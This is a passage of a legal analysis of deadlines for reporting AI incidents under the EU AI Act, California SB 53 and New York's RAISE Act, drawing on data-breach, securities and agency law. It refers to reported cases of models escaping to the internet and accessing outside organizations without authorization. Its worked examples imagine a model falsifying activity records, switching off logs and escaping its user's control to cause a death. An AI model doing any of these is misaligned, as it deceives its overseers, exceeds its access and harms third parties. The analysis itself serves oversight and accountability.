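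That amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the duty. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Latvijas Banka says incident reporting will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are products or safety components under EU product law.

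The postponement in effect delays Article 73 too, even though that article is in Chapter IX and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponement as covering most of the obligations in Chapter III. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that the new dates apply to systems classified as high-risk under Article 6. Until that classification takes effect, Article 73 has no systems to cover. The delay does not affect Article 55, so providers of general-purpose models cannot use it as a reason to wait.

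### Enforcement so far

The Commission has begun to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, but it has not publicly made the timing of incident reports an issue. On 9 October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In a speech in Dublin five days later, quoted by Constantin, she listed security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used" among the subjects. Monitoring affects how soon a provider learns of an incident, but Virkkunen did not mention reporting deadlines.

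Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under investigation. The inquiry covers the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to Constantin's account of the report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

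Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month or delay them until January. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organizations based in the EU. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources described a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research, not late reporting. If the Commission finds a breach of the Act, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

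OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Küsters, by contrast, argues that the incident probably fell outside the reporting rules.

The RubyGems incident, which OpenAI did not formally report, comes closest to a dispute over reporting. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this but said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. That suggests informal contact with the AI Office does not replace a report. Euractiv also notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a provider must report it.

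The incident shows why the date of awareness could matter. It took place in May, the same month OpenAI's staff noticed models reaching the internet, but Euractiv described it as recently discovered. Staff could have known in May that models had escaped without knowing that they had interacted with RubyGems. If the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach, the code's five-day reporting period would start on the day OpenAI connected its models to the incident, which could have been months later.

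OpenAI might also argue that any failure to report on time was complete before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Commission could answer that the duty already applied to newly released models and that a provider that still has not reported remains in breach.

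## How data-breach and securities law read the same words

Hospitals that lose patient records, banks that suffer break-ins and investors who sue over fraud all have deadlines that, like those in the AI laws, depend on when someone discovered, determined or became aware of something. Courts and regulators have already interpreted those words. Their interpretations don't bind anyone who applies SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU AI Act, but they are the obvious place for a lawyer to look when arguing about whether a preprint made a developer aware of an incident.

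### Health privacy: a written standard of diligence

Under HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of medical records, hospitals and health insurers must notify patients after a breach of unsecured health information. Under section 164.404 in eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, a breach counts as discovered on the first day it is known to the organization or "by exercising reasonable diligence would have been known" to it. The organization must then notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 calendar days.

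The Department of Health and Human Services, which wrote the rule, says the 60 days begin "when the incident is first known", even if it's still unclear whether the incident is legally a breach. Its commentary is reproduced in *HIPAA Regulations*, a guide by the law firm Bricker Graydon. The 60 days give the organization time to investigate, so it can't wait for the results before it starts counting.

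The rule also covers inconclusive investigations. It presumes that a disclosure of health information that the privacy rules do not permit is a breach, unless the organization can demonstrate a low probability that the information was compromised. The organization must assess at least four factors, including who received the information and whether that person viewed it. Neither American AI law contains such a presumption, so a developer that cannot decide whether a model's falsified records show an increased risk of catastrophe does not have to assume that they do.

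The diligence standard covers many tips from outsiders, although the section doesn't mention them. Suppose a security researcher emails a clinic on 1 February 2027 with a link to patient files that anyone can open. If a careful clinic would have read the message and followed the link that day, the clinic counts as having discovered the breach that day, even if nobody reads the email until March. Its notices are due by 2 April. If the researcher only posts the link on an obscure forum, the rule gives no guidance on whether diligence includes reading forums.

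SB 53 gives California developers 15 days to report, and the department's account of the investigation under the health rule supports treating those days as time to check and classify an event whose basic facts are known. The diligence standard is harder to apply in California because it depends on words that SB 53 lacks. The health rule also requires the notice to give the date of discovery, if known, which lets a reader measure the delay. California and New York don't include that date in their minimum requirements for incident reports.

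### Securities law: diligence read into a bare word

A federal statute lets investors sue for securities fraud only within "2 years after the discovery of the facts constituting the violation" and no later than five years after the violation. Although the statute doesn't mention diligence, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. v. Reynolds et al* (2010) that the two years begin when the investor discovers the facts or when a reasonably diligent investor would have discovered them, whichever comes first.

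The case resembles the preprint problem because the early warnings were public. In March 2000 the drug company Merck announced a study in which about four in 1,000 users of its painkiller Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with one in 1,000 users of another painkiller. Merck suggested that the other drug protected the heart. In September 2001 regulators released a letter in which they called Merck's marketing of Vioxx misleading, and several lawsuits followed. Investors sued Merck for fraud on 6 November 2003, so their claim was too late if discovery occurred before 6 November 2001.

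The Court held that the claim was on time. The published material gave investors reasons to doubt Merck's explanation, but it did not show that Merck intended to deceive them, which this kind of fraud requires.

Merck had argued that the two-year limit should run from "inquiry notice", the point at which a reasonable person would start to investigate. The justices disagreed, holding that even for an investor who never investigates, the two years start only when a diligent investigation would have uncovered the facts. They quoted a lower court's estimate that such an investigation could take "as little as a few days or as much as a few years". Under the same approach, an alarming preprint would give a developer a reason to search its logs, but the reporting clock would start only when a diligent search would have confirmed the episode.

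The ruling on intent would also help a developer. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that a wrong forecast of a company's earnings doesn't show whether the speaker lied or made an honest mistake. A false entry in a model's activity record might likewise come from an ordinary error, so a paper that documents only the entry doesn't establish whether the model used deceptive techniques, which is part of the statutory category. A developer could try to extend this reasoning to the requirement of increased catastrophic risk, arguing that it had discovered nothing until it had facts about that risk too. The ruling gives limited support for that argument because the justices declined to decide whether an investor must also discover the other elements of a claim, such as a financial loss.

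The decision is weaker authority on the meaning of "discovering" in SB 53. The Court admitted that its interpretation was not obvious from the statute's language, and relied on history. For more than a century, courts had treated a fraud as discovered once diligence could have revealed it, and Congress had reused the established wording in 2002. Incident reporting for AI has no such history. However, one of the decisions the Court cited for the usual reading came from a California appeals court, *Davis v. Hibernia Savings & Loan Society* (1913). A regulator could therefore argue that the state's legislators chose a word with a known legal meaning. The developer would answer that this meaning applies to time limits for lawsuits.

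### European data protection: a short investigation before awareness

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an organization 72 hours to report a personal data breach "after having become aware of it". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, says in its Guidelines 9/2022 that an organization is aware when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data.

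Unlike the other three sources, these guidelines expressly address tips from outsiders. When an individual, a news outlet or anyone else reports a possible breach, the organization may carry out "a short period of investigation" to establish whether a breach has occurred. The Board does not regard the organization as aware of a breach during that time.

The stronger the evidence that comes with a tip, the less checking a company may do before it counts as aware of a breach. In one of the Board's examples, someone who has accidentally received a customer's data tells the company and supplies proof, and the company is aware at once. In another, a man reports an email that impersonates a company and contains details of his real use of its service. The company may investigate first, and becomes aware when it finds the intruder in its network. The source of the tip also matters. If a contractor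 that handles data for a company reports a breach of that data, the company should in principle count as aware as soon as it hears.

A preprint that reproduced a real customer's private records would be like the first example. One that listed request identifiers would be closer to the second, because the developer would still have to look them up, though this might take only an hour. A screenshot on social media with no date or model version would justify a longer search.

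The Board also says the investigation should begin as soon as possible and, except in rare cases, finish soon after the first alert. If an organization doesn't act promptly on a tip and the breach proves real, the authorities could treat the delay as a failure to notify. A company therefore gains nothing by leaving a researcher's email unopened. The Board bases this on the GDPR's security provisions, which call for measures to establish immediately whether a breach has happened.

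A commenter on the guidelines asked whether "short" meant a day, a week or a month, but the guidelines give no figure. They do make a wrong guess less risky, because there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. An organization that reports a lost memory stick and later finds it can update its report.

This approach fits the EU code of practice best, since the code's deadlines also run from when a signatory becomes "aware". In the hospital example, on 1 February the head of safety read the preprint about the death in Lyon. Her team matched its identifiers to the company's logs on 8 February, which is when the company became aware under the Board's definition. But if the matching took only an afternoon and nobody started until the following week, a regulator could count most of those seven days as delay.

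There are reasons not to copy the whole approach. The Board interprets data protection law, its guidelines are not binding, and the AI Office may read "aware" differently. The time limits also differ. A signatory with 10 days to report a death can do much of the checking in that time, so it has less need to check a tip before the time limit starts than an organization with 72 hours to report a data breach.

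Some outside findings will fall directly under the GDPR. If a paper shows that a model disclosed real users' conversations to strangers, the developer may have to report this to a data protection authority within 72 hours, whether or not it is also a serious incident under the AI Act.

### New York's financial regulator: the company's own determination

New York's cybersecurity rule for banks, insurers and other financial firms has the trigger most similar to the RAISE Act's determination trigger. Section 500.17, as amended in the New York Department of Financial Services' *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023), requires notice "as promptly as possible" and no more than 72 hours "after determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred".

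The New York Department of Financial Services' first proposal, in 2016, counted the 72 hours from when a firm became aware of an event. Some commenters objected that in the first few days a firm is still working out what happened. In its *Assessment of Public Comments for New Part 500 to 23 NYCRR*, the department called 72 hours "essential to protect the markets" and kept it, but narrowed the range of reportable events and changed the starting point to "a determination". The new starting point naturally allows time for investigation, though the department didn't say that was its purpose.

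Other commenters wanted a time limit for identifying a breach. The department declined to add one, saying that the proposal and its general supervisory powers were sufficient. The rule's fixed period therefore starts only once a firm has made a determination. In the notice provision, only the phrase "as promptly as possible" might apply to a firm that takes too long to make one.

The 2023 amendment replaced "from a determination" with "after determining". Data Protection Report's *NYDFS finalizes cybersecurity rule amendments* (2023) quotes the department's explanation, which concerned incidents at a firm's outside service providers. For these incidents, the 72 hours start "when the covered entity makes its determination that reporting is required". On that account, the firm itself must determine both the facts and whether it has a legal duty to report.

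The final RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, uses the older phrase, "from a determination", which leaves unclear who makes the determination. The department had removed that ambiguity from its own rule. Since the new AI office belongs to the same department, its officials will probably resolve the ambiguity the same way, by leaving the determination to the developer.

The financial rule doesn't address tips from strangers, but it does cover incidents at service providers. Big I New York, a trade association, tells insurance agents that their determination "could be" the moment when a provider informs them of a breach. This advice fits only loosely with the department's explanation, under which the firm must still decide that it has to report. Even on the association's view, the warning comes from a business partner describing its own systems, which is a more certain source than a university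 group describing a developer's model from outside.

The financial rule cannot help interpret the RAISE Act's other trigger, reasonable belief. A closer comparison is New York's 2025 law on cyberattacks against local bodies such as school districts. A district must report an incident within 72 hours of when it "reasonably believes the incident has occurred", according to the New York State School Boards Association's guide *New state reporting requirements on cybersecurity incidents in effect* (2025). On that wording, the district must actually hold the belief, so a school official who wrongly dismissed a convincing warning could say that she never believed it, an excuse that the RAISE Act's objective standard rules out.

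### What legislative silence shows

Drafters who want constructive knowledge to count can say so, as the health rule's drafters did. SB 53's reporting section has no equivalent phrase, and a developer would argue that a court should not add one.

Justice Antonin Scalia made the same kind of argument in the Merck case, in a separate opinion that Justice Clarence Thomas joined. He wrote that "discovery" ordinarily means actually learning something new. An older securities statute sets a time limit that runs from discovery or from when discovery "should have been made by the exercise of reasonable diligence". If "discovery" already included what diligence would reveal, those words would be pointless. Congress left them out of the later statute, so he would have counted only actual discovery.

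Six justices disagreed, pointing out that Congress had elsewhere written "actual knowledge" when it wanted only that to count. Justice John Paul Stevens would have left the question for a case in which it affected the result. A statute's silence can support either side, and SB 53's reporting section contains neither "actual knowledge" nor "should have known."

Scalia also had the advantage of comparing two federal statutes on the same subject. A developer would be comparing the health rule with SB 53, which come from different governments and deal with different subjects, so the contrast between them is weaker evidence of what California's legislators intended.

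Even so, SB 53's silence on diligence favours the developer. In the Merck case, the long-established meaning of "discovery" in time limits for lawsuits outweighed the statute's silence. The health rule is a closer model for SB 53 because it also tells an organization when to report something, and its drafters did not rely on the word "discovery" alone to include diligence. A regulator could respond that California requires SB 53 to be construed liberally, but that general instruction is a weak basis for reading a duty of care into a single verb.

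### Time limits for lawsuits and duties to warn

The two kinds of deadline also have different starting points. The time to sue normally runs from when the claim is complete, even if the victim doesn't know about it. Courts made an exception for fraud because it could otherwise stay hidden until the victim's right to sue had expired. The diligence standard limits that exception so that someone who ignores obvious signs of fraud cannot delay the deadline indefinitely.

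SB 53's reporting clock has no earlier starting point, so a diligence standard would create a reporting duty for a developer that did not know about the incident, rather than limit an exception.

A regulator could argue that the difference in purpose supports the opposite conclusion. An investor who fails to investigate mostly harms himself, but a developer that fails to investigate may leave other people in danger. On this view, a duty to warn needs a diligence standard more than a time limit on investors' claims does. That argument is persuasive as policy, and the health rule adopts it. But the health rule includes the standard explicitly, and it allows 60 days where SB 53 allows 15. Legislators should decide whether to adopt the same standard for AI developers and how much time to give them.

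### How long a developer could spend checking a claim

The four approaches can produce deadlines weeks apart. In the bookkeeping example, the head of safety reads the preprint on 1 February 2027. A diligent check of the logs would confirm the episode by 5 February, but her team starts late and confirms it on 22 February. The table shows when a 15-day reporting period like California's would start and end if a court applied each approach.

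| Approach | Day the period starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Health privacy rule | 1 February if reading the paper made the episode known, otherwise 5 February | 16 or 20 February |
| Merck decision | 5 February, when a diligent check would have confirmed the episode | 20 February |
| European Data Protection Board | 22 February, though a regulator could treat the late start as a failure to notify | 9 March |
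| New York financial rule | The day the company decides that it must report, here 22 February at the earliest | 9 March or later |

The period starts soonest under the health rule. Once the company knows the basic facts, any further checking happens within the 15 days. The company could argue that on 1 February it had only a claim from a stranger's paper, not knowledge of an incident, but that would gain it just four days.

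Under the Merck approach, the time allowed depends on how difficult the work is. If the paper lists request identifiers, a diligent developer might need a day or two. If the researchers withheld the customer's name and the date, so that engineers had to search months of logs, three weeks could be reasonable. A developer relying on this would need to show that the search was slow because it was difficult.

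The European Board's approach would suit the first of those cases but be hard to apply in the second. A few days can fairly be called "short" when the records exist and the paper indicates where to look. Three weeks would have to qualify as one of the rare exceptions, and the company would also have to show that it began promptly. The team in the example did not begin promptly.

New York's financial rule sets no fixed limit on how long a company can spend checking whether an incident occurred. A developer is unlikely to have the same freedom under the RAISE Act, because the reasonable-belief trigger can start the 72 hours before the developer determines that an incident occurred. If a detailed preprint reported the incident, the developer would have to do most of its checking after filing.

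In California, a developer can avoid the dispute by counting 15 days from the day its staff first read the paper. A report filed by 16 February would be on time under all four approaches, unless a court decided that the company should have found the paper sooner.

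## Whose knowledge counts and what a researcher's advance notice does

A developer that starts its 15-day reporting period when staff first read a paper has to decide whose reading starts it. The largest AI companies employ thousands of people, many of whom follow new research out of interest, so one of them may read a striking preprint within hours of its release. If any employee's reading were enough, some reporting periods would end before anyone responsible for incidents had heard of the finding, but few would ever begin if only the chief executive's reading counted.

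### When an employee's knowledge becomes the company's

Neither state law specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's. Under the US health privacy rule, by contrast, a hospital is treated as knowing of a breach once any member of its workforce knows, apart from the person who committed it. For the AI laws, a court would probably fall back on imputation, the agency-law doctrine under which an agent's knowledge can count as that of the principal, the person or company the agent acts for. A company's employees are its agents.

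The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, states the general American rule in its Restatement (Third) of Agency. A principal has notice of a fact that an agent "knows or has reason to know" if the fact is "material to the agent's duties to the principal". A federal appeals court cited this rule in a dispute over roofing shingles whose maker had printed its terms on the packaging. Roofers working for the homeowners had opened the packages and could read the terms, so the court treated the homeowners as having notice of them.

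In California, under section 2332 of FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a principal counts as notified of anything its agent has been notified of, if honesty and "ordinary care and diligence" would require the agent to pass it on. In New York, knowledge that an agent acquires while acting within the scope of the job binds the principal even if the agent never tells anyone, as a court repeated in New York Courts' *Chaikovska v Ernst & Young, LLP*.

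The employee's role matters under each version. The fact that a model falsified its activity records affects the duties of an incident team member who reads about it, but not those of a payroll clerk. A vague job description does not necessarily protect the company. In *Rhinock v. Price* (1933), the evidence did not clearly define a car salesman's authority, but a California court still imputed his knowledge to the dealership because he had learned the facts while trying to do his job.

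A developer could object that imputation is meant to protect people who deal with an agent, and that Cal OES has no dealings with an engineer who reads a preprint. In *Lucas v. Pollock* (1992), which the legal research service Alexi excerpts, a California appeals court repeated that the rule applies only in favour of "a third person dealing with the agent", who is entitled to rely on what the agent knows.

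That objection can't succeed completely, because a company knows things only through its people. If nobody's knowledge counted, no developer could ever discover an incident. The narrowest workable rule would count only the knowledge of staff whom the company has made responsible for incidents.

Some courts have gone much further in reporting cases. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals and approved combining what different employees knew. Under that approach, if one engineer had read the preprint and another had noticed a gap in the monitoring records, the company might have a reasonable belief that neither engineer had alone. Other courts have refused to combine employees' knowledge.

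The EU AI Act has no rule for general-purpose models on whose knowledge counts as the developer's, and national laws in Europe differ on the question. The closest provision in the EU AI Office code requires signatories to define who manages the response to serious incidents. One accepted way is to assign the job to suitable executives, who delegate parts of it to operational managers. The Commission would have a strong case that a signatory is aware of an incident once those executives or managers are.

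### Five ways a finding can reach a company

The preprint of 1 February 2027 described a model falsifying its activity records on 12 January. Several people could tell the developer about it, or no one might.

**A safety researcher reads the paper at work.** Assessing such claims is part of her job, and ordinary care requires her to tell the incident team. Under all the American versions of the rule, her knowledge counts as the company's that day, even if she goes on holiday without mentioning it. On a first reading, though, she may know only that someone has made a claim.

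**An engineer at home sees a post about it.** New York's test favours the company because he learned of it outside work. The Restatement and California's code focus on his duties, and neither passage mentions where he was. If he maintains the monitoring system that the model deceived, the post is relevant to his work wherever he reads it. If he designs the billing page, it probably isn't, unless the company tells all staff to forward credible safety claims. That instruction makes forwarding them part of everyone's job, so a company with a good internal policy may acquire knowledge through more of its employees.

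**A researcher emails advance notice to a support inbox that nobody checks.** No employee knows about the incident, so there is no knowledge to impute to the developer. Many legal notices take effect when they arrive at the right address, but the duties in the incident laws depend on the developer discovering, learning of or becoming aware of the incident. If the developer published this address as the contact mechanism that New York law requires in transparency reports, a regulator could argue that an unread inbox doesn't qualify. That would make the transparency report deficient, but it wouldn't make an incident report late.

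American agency law treats software as its user's instrument, so an automated tool that flags the research has no knowledge that could count as the developer's. Once the alert reaches someone whose job is to read alerts, that person arguably has "reason to know" what it says, even without reading it. Whether the developer has then "discovered" or "learned" anything is doubtful. A regulator would argue that a company shouldn't be treated as knowing less because it replaced its human readers with a program, and this argument will matter more as developers use AI agents to sort incoming reports.

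**An employee co-wrote it.** A joint paper is only partly an outside finding, and the company may have known its contents before publication. If the employee confirmed the episode on 20 January as part of her job, the New York report was due on 23 January and the California report on 4 February. The preprint appeared nine days after the New York deadline.

She might instead have done the work in a second job at a university, after promising her co-authors confidentiality. Agency law generally does not impute an agent's knowledge of a fact to the principal if the agent owes someone else a duty not to disclose it. The company's consent to the arrangement could weaken that defence. *Liability Of Principal To Third Parties Part 3*, an old legal text on Chest of Books, states a related rule that a principal who knowingly lets an agent also act for the other side in a transaction cannot deny having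 the agent's knowledge. The comparison is loose because academic co-authors are not the other side of a transaction. A confidentiality agreement that lets the employee tell her company's incident team about any harm would be safer.

A different exception may apply when employees hide an incident. Loewenstein (2013) explains in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* that a principal is not treated as knowing what an agent learned through conduct entirely adverse to the principal. An engineer who conceals falsified logs to protect a product launch is acting at least partly for the company's benefit, so the conduct is not entirely adverse. In *Chaikovska*, the court refused to apply the exception where managers had altered their company's books to obtain funding for it.

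### Wilful blindness and negligence

Many areas of law treat wilful blindness as equivalent to actual knowledge. The U.S. Supreme Court set out a widely used test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which a manufacturer copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. Under the test, a defendant is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. A defendant who should have known of the risk but didn't is only negligent.

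Suppose the head of safety receives an email titled "Logs of the 12 January incident", thinks it is probably genuine, and tells her team not to open the attachment until after a product launch. This meets both conditions. But if the email stays unread because two people handle 3,000 messages a week, the company is negligent at most.

A general instruction to avoid outside research is harder to classify. The instruction is deliberate, but the company may have no belief about any particular incident, so the first condition may not be met. The company's position weakens each time it receives a warning about the same model and does not open the evidence.

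The distinction between negligence and deliberate avoidance matters most where the duty to report requires actual knowledge, as New York's "learning" does. If a court read California's "discovering" to include what diligence would reveal, negligence would be enough to trigger the duty, without proof that the company deliberately avoided finding out.

### How researchers report flaws to developers

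A researcher who wants to give a developer private notice first has to find the right address. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing options, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, while a form run by the non-profit research organization MITRE has 53.

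Most AI companies also define narrowly which problems they want reported to them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, a much wider group than frontier developers. They found that 36 percent had no established policy and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. Vendors most often excluded hallucinations and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safety restrictions).

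The largest developers offer more. Anthropic lists a form for security flaws, bug bounties run through the company HackerOne, and an email address for jailbreaks and other safety concerns. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that are not conventional security flaws, including harmful actions by its agents. The bounty excludes ordinary jailbreaks, but OpenAI pays for some of them through private programmes. In July, OpenAI (2026) made permanent its private bounty for jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

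Bounty rules are a poor guide to whether a submission starts the deadline for reporting an incident. OpenAI requires attacks in which hostile text takes over a user's agent to be reproducible at least half the time, but the incident laws also cover events that happen only once. An employee who rejects a submission as out of scope has still read it, so if it contains convincing evidence of a death, the company may now know about the death.

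It can be unclear whether a developer knows about a report that only an outside contractor has read. Longpre and colleagues note that the bounty company Bugcrowd triages reports for OpenAI. A regulator could argue that such a contractor is the developer's agent for that task. Under New York's general rule, the developer would then be treated as knowing what the contractor knows, even if the contractor never forwarded the report. A developer can reduce that risk by requiring contractors to pass on any claim of real harm the same day.

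Longpre and other researchers argued in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, for a better system for disclosing flaws that third parties find. FLARE-AI turns the idea into an open-source form with six required fields. A researcher completes the form once and can send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. The form accepts any kind of flaw, and one of its first questions is whether the flaw has already caused harm. If the researcher answers yes, the recipient will find it harder to say later that it thought the report described a laboratory finding.

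Longpre and colleagues developed the FLARE-AI form with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, and several of the organizations involved have committed to receiving reports made with it. They found that most existing forms collect only the model's name, although developers also need the version, how the model was accessed, and the location. Those details also help establish that an incident occurred and which laws apply. FLARE-AI doesn't format reports for regulators, so using it does not replace a report under any of the three regimes.

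Fear of legal action can also delay notice, since a company's terms of use may prohibit the testing that revealed the problem. In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard "safe harbor" that companies can adopt to authorize good-faith AI research and protect the researchers.

### The 30-business-day limit on delaying publication

The EU code also protects independent evaluators from retaliation if they meet certain conditions. For example, they must not deliberately disrupt the model or use their findings to make threats, and they must follow the signatory's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

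That procedure must limit any delay to publication to 30 business days from the day the signatory "is made aware of the findings". A longer delay must be exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase systemic risk. A signatory can also agree to a shorter delay or none. This protection covers evaluators the signatory has selected under published criteria. A researcher with an ordinary paid account may not be able to rely on it, but the code doesn't require them to wait either.

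The publication limit's 30 days begin when the signatory is made aware of *findings*, whereas the code's deadline for an incident report begins when the signatory becomes aware of its model's *involvement in the incident*. A vague account could therefore start the first period and not the second. But a signatory that counts its 30 days from 1 March has accepted that it received the findings that day. If those findings included clear evidence of a death, it would struggle to argue that it became aware of its model's involvement only weeks later.

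A developer that asks for a longer delay because publication would be dangerous is also treating the finding as credible, which is hard to reconcile with telling a regulator that it didn't believe the logs.

### A death reported on Monday 1 March 2027

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 an evaluator with protected access sends a developer convincing logs showing that a model escaped its user's control and caused a death. A member of the developer's incident team reads them that morning. The developer has signed the EU code, the model is on the market in Europe, and both state laws apply. If this notice makes the developer aware under all three regimes, the dates are as follows.

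| Date in 2027 | What is due |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March | A warning to the police or another suitable authority, if the company discovers that the incident puts others in imminent danger |
| Thursday 4 March | Report to DIGIT in New York |
| Thursday 11 March | Initial report to the AI Office under the EU code |
| Tuesday 16 March | Report to Cal OES in California |
| Thursday 8 April | First update to the AI Office, if the company filed on 11 March and the incident is unresolved |
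| Monday 12 April | End of the longest normal delay to publication, ignoring public holidays |

The latest deadline for the three initial reports falls almost four weeks before the developer has to let the paper appear. Public holidays would widen the gap, since the delay could last until 14 April where Good Friday and Easter Monday don't count as business days.

The result holds even if the company doesn't accept the logs immediately. If it needed until Friday 5 March to match them to its own records, the EU deadline could move to 15 March and California's to 20 March. New York's would probably still be 4 March, because convincing logs can support a reasonable belief before anyone has checked them. The California deadline would fall after 12 April only if the company discovered the incident later than 28 March, four weeks after it received the evidence.

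An agreement to delay publication does not extend any of these deadlines. It restricts what the researcher publishes, and the developer's duty to report comes from statute or, for the EU deadline, from the code.

The paper may later be evidence against a developer that missed a reporting deadline. Security researchers often include a disclosure history in their publications, with the date of each message and reply. If that history showed that the company received the logs on 1 March and answered on 2 March, an attorney general could use it to establish when the reporting period began.

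### When the regulator hears first

A researcher can also report directly to a regulator, for instance through the Cal OES portal or the similar channel that New York's act requires. Signatories to the EU code commit to making it easier for users and other third parties to report incidents to the company or to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. A signatory would therefore have little basis for claiming that an evaluator broke an agreement to delay publication by telling the AI Office.

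This route can postpone the developer's deadlines. Suppose the evaluator sends the logs only to regulators on 1 March, and each regulator forwards them to the company with questions on 15 March. If the company first learns of the death that day, its reports are due on 18 March in New York, 25 March under the EU code and 30 March in California. Each date is two weeks later than if the evaluator had written to the company on 1 March. The delay could be much longer in New York and California, whose offices have no duty to review reports from the public.

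A regulator's inquiry is harder to overlook than a researcher's email. In New York it goes to the contact whom each large developer must name for that purpose, so it would be hard for the company to argue that it didn't know what the contact knew. But the inquiry gives the company the facts only if the regulator includes them, for example by enclosing the logs, and not if the regulator just asks whether the company had any incidents in February. If the company suspects what that question is about and decides not to look, it risks a finding of wilful blindness.

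The regulator's prior knowledge doesn't excuse the developer from filing. Neither state law makes an exception for incidents the office already knows about, and the RubyGems case suggests the Commission doesn't make one either.

A researcher whose main concern is speed can send the same evidence to the developer and the regulators on the same day. The developer's time to report can then begin at once, and the regulators have a dated copy to compare with whatever the company files. The researcher can't enforce the deadline, because New York's act creates no private right to sue and California leaves civil penalties to its Attorney General. The reports should stay confidential until the paper appears. The California section's exemption from public records requests, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, covers any report of a critical safety incident submitted under that section, not only reports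 from developers.

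## Whether developers must monitor outside research

Many researchers publish their evidence without sending it to the developer, and the three regimes differ most on whether the developer must look for it. Companies that have signed the EU code promise to review outside sources for signs of serious incidents. California and New York do not require this, but a large developer can bind itself to do so through the safety framework that both states require it to publish.

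### What signatories to the EU code have promised

The promise is in Measure 9.1, which covers how signatories identify serious incidents. In the text on the Future of Life Institute's website, signatories "will" review other sources for this purpose. The measure's examples are research papers, incident databases, social media posts, and reports from the police and the press. Signatories can also learn of outside research through two other measures.

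| Measure | What signatories commit to | What the code lists only as examples | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Search for information about each systemic risk that is not tied to one model | Web searches, literature reviews, incident databases, expert interviews | During a full risk assessment |
| 3.5 | Monitor a released model, taking the listed methods into account | User feedback, bug bounties, watching public forums and social media, supporting academic study of the model | From release until retirement |
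| 9.1 | Review other sources for serious incidents, and tell outsiders how to report them | Police and media reports, social media posts, research papers, incident databases | Throughout the model's life, including development |

One paper can be relevant to all three measures. In an earlier example, a model switched off a simulated office's activity log in 120 of 1,000 runs. Suppose the paper's introduction also mentions a hospital where the same model switched off a real log and a patient suffered serious harm. A developer reviewing literature under Measure 3.1 would use the paper as evidence about deceptive models in general. Under Measure 3.5, the paper is information about what this model tends to do. Measure 9.1 applies to the hospital case, the only part of the paper that may describe a serious incident.

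The measures also differ in timing. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they release a model and normally at least every six months afterwards for their most capable models, so they could take months to review a paper that appears just after a literature review. Monitoring under Measure 3.5 is continuous but begins only at release. Measure 9.1 is the relevant promise for findings about unreleased models, such as the agents that may have been behind the posts on the German wiki.

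Under Measure 9.1, signatories only have to "consider" the monitoring methods listed in Measure 3.5 when they track incidents, but they "will" review other sources, which makes the review a commitment. The sources named are examples, because the list begins with "such as". Elsewhere the code uses "including", which its glossary defines as introducing a minimum that signatories must cover. A signatory that reads news reports and incident databases but no research could argue that the drafters chose the weaker phrase on purpose.

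Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) takes the stricter view that signatories must monitor external sources such as media reports and research papers. That reading goes slightly further than the code's wording, but it is close to how the AI Office would probably apply it. The code's recitals call for interpreting every measure in light of its purpose, and research papers often contain the most detailed evidence about a model. A signatory would struggle to justify ignoring a source that the drafters named, though it could justify reading some sources less thoroughly than others.

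The code doesn't set a search frequency or a minimum number of papers. Signatories commit to "appropriate" processes, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company whose models run in thousands of hospitals could probably defend a weekly search for papers that name its models, but a yearly search would be hard to defend.

### Findings that are not incidents

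Most safety papers describe no incident, but a signatory may still have to act on them. The documents most likely to need revision are its safety framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risk across all its models, and its Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why a particular model's risks are acceptable.

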